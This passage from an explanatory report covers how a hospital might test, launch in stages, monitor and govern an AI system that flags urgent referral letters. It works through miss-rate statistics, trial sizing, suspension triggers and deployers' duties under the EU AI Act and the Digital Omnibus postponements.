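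An ethical problem arises if the model flags a patient as urgent but a nurse has marked them as routine. A doctor outside the nursing team could read these disagreements the same day and step in if needed. At roughly 40 letters a day, this would take a little over three hours. The run would then not be completely silent, but the nurses would still work without the model's help.

If the system missed none of 300 urgent letters, that would support the claim that its miss rate is below 1%. The final count may take up to two months, because the hospital may discover some misses only when patients reach the top of the routine list.

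A good model can easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of urgent letters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of missing none in 300. Even one that misses 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing. The hospital could therefore decide in advance to extend the test after a single miss until it has about 474 urgent letters, which takes 119 days in total. If there is still only one miss, the upper bound is again about 1%. But allowing this extension raises the probability of accepting a model whose true miss rate is 1% from about 5% to 7.5%. If the hospital decides to extend the test only after seeing the results, the bound is no longer reliable.

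A model that fails should not go live in this role. The hospital can look for a narrower use, but it has to test that use on new letters.

### Launch in stages with a comparison group

Silent running cannot show whether patients see a specialist sooner, so the hospital should launch the system in part of its work and compare the results with the rest. Randomly assigning individual patients could give misleading results, because a flagged patient may take an urgent appointment from someone in the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of random assignment to account for such effects. The hospital could randomly assign whole departments that don't share appointments.

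Suppose urgent patients' waiting times have a standard deviation of four days, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one day. The number of urgent patients it needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 251

With two urgent patients a day in each group, this takes about 126 days. Patients in the same department tend to have similar waits, so it would actually take longer. Serious harm is much rarer, and as the Penda trial showed, even thousands of patients may be too few to measure an effect on it.

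If waits do not improve, the system may still save about 13 hours of nurses' time a day. That could be a good reason to keep it, but the hospital should then stop claiming that it speeds up urgent care. If the system misses more urgent patients than the nurses do alone, the hospital should return to the old arrangement.

### Monitor, with a fallback and redress

Before launch, the hospital should decide which events will trigger action and who will act. For example:

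- If the model flags fewer than 18% or more than 25% of a week's letters, the nurse in charge looks for a change in the letters or a technical fault. The usual share is about 22%, and chance alone would rarely move it that far.
- If the developer changes the model, the nurses go back to reading every letter until the new version has passed a rerun of the hospital's test letters.
- If staff find two urgent patients on the routine list in one month, the medical director suspends the system.

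The last trigger separates good models from bad ones quite well. If there are 120 urgent patients a month and staff find every miss, a model that misses 0.1% of those patients would set off the trigger in fewer than 1% of months, and a model that misses 5% would set it off in about 98%.

The hard part is finding the urgent letters that the system misses. If the miss rate is 1%, the system fails to flag an urgent letter about once every 25 days, among some 4,000 routine ones. A nurse who reads 20 unflagged letters a day would find a missed urgent letter about twice a year. Reading a sample this size can reveal a widespread fault, but to find rare misses the hospital has to track patients on the routine list who later come in as emergencies.

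The fallback is for nurses to read all 200 letters. That takes 17 hours of nursing time a day, so it won't work if the hospital has moved those nurses to other jobs. Regular days without the model would keep the nurses in practice and show whether enough of them are available.

Patients and their doctors need a way to ask for a nurse to read a letter, and the nurse must be able to overrule the model. Mukundan and colleagues add that when a fault is systematic, the institution should reconsider every similar case. If the model has ignored attachments for a month, the hospital should reread all of that month's unflagged letters with attachments, even if nobody has complained.

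### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Mukundan and colleagues explain that the framework treats validity and reliability as a foundation of trustworthy AI and covers how organisations should demonstrate both before deployment. Its playbook recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions it was tested for. It also discusses the danger of using proxies for qualities such as honesty.

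The EU AI Act is binding. Its high-risk category covers uses such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and scoring exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of these systems must do:

- follow the developer's instructions and assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
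- monitor the system, suspend it and notify the developer and the authorities if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
- tell people when they use the system to make or assist decisions about them.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Emergency patient triage is a listed use, but some medical software comes under the product rules, so the hospital would need legal advice on which date applies.

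A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. The Omnibus also relaxed a duty on all deployers, who no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI but must still take measures to help them learn.

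Public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that use AI to score credit also have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare and housing as examples of public services.

Some deployers will have further duties because the law also counts them as providers, meaning those who develop a system and supply it or put it into service under their own name. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include systems an organisation develops for its own use. A hospital that builds its own letter sorter on a general-purpose model could therefore be both provider and deployer.

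A bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, and it keeps the system's logs with the records that law already requires.

A deployer could comply with Article 26 and still not know how many urgent patients its system misses, because the article sets no accuracy level and does not require a test on the deployer's own cases. Six months of logs may also not be enough, since the lender in the earlier example waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A deployer needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

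### Do these checks delay useful tools?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. EU lawmakers partly agree, acknowledging in the Omnibus that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

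Delaying the launch can also harm patients. If the model would get each urgent patient seen two days sooner, running it silently for 75 days makes 300 patients wait an extra two days each, or 600 days in total. Launching immediately would be worse if the model and nurses together missed 7% of urgent patients instead of the current 2%. Then 15 more of the 300 would wait about 60 days each, or 900 days in total, and one 60-day wait is probably more dangerous than 30 waits of two days.

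But such a high miss rate is unlikely after a clean test on 300 past letters, unless live letters differ a lot from old ones or the nurses dismiss many flagged letters. The objection therefore has some force, because on these figures a full silent run could harm patients more than it helps them.

The hospital can largely avoid this disadvantage by starting with a safer use, in which the model only sets the order in which nurses read the letters. Nurses would read flagged letters on the day they arrive and still read all the others within about two days. Most of the urgent patients would benefit immediately, and any the model missed would wait about as long as they do now. This use could begin after the test on past letters and a week or two of silent running to find technical faults. The nurses' decisions on unflagged letters would help show whether the model could safely be used for more.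 The main danger is that nurses start to skim those letters, so the hospital should check that they don't miss more urgent patients than before. Starting this way would also delay the savings in nurses' time.

Mukundan and colleagues also recommend stricter review where the consequences are more severe or the evidence is harder to interpret. A tool that suggests clearer wording for appointment letters, which staff check before sending, may need only a day of testing on old letters. A system that refuses rent aid needs nearly the whole sequence, because a family may lose its home before an appeal succeeds.

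Small organisations need as many cases as large ones under the 3/n rule, so collecting them takes longer. A clinic with 20 letters a day would need 750 days to collect 300 urgent ones. It could pool cases with similar clinics and run a shorter local test to check that its own letters and staff don't differ much from theirs. Until then, people at the clinic should keep reading every letter.

An error can be reversed only if someone notices it. A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan if the applicant appeals, but many applicants will accept the refusal. A deployer that wants to justify lighter checks because errors are reversible should first find out how many of its errors are noticed in time to correct them.
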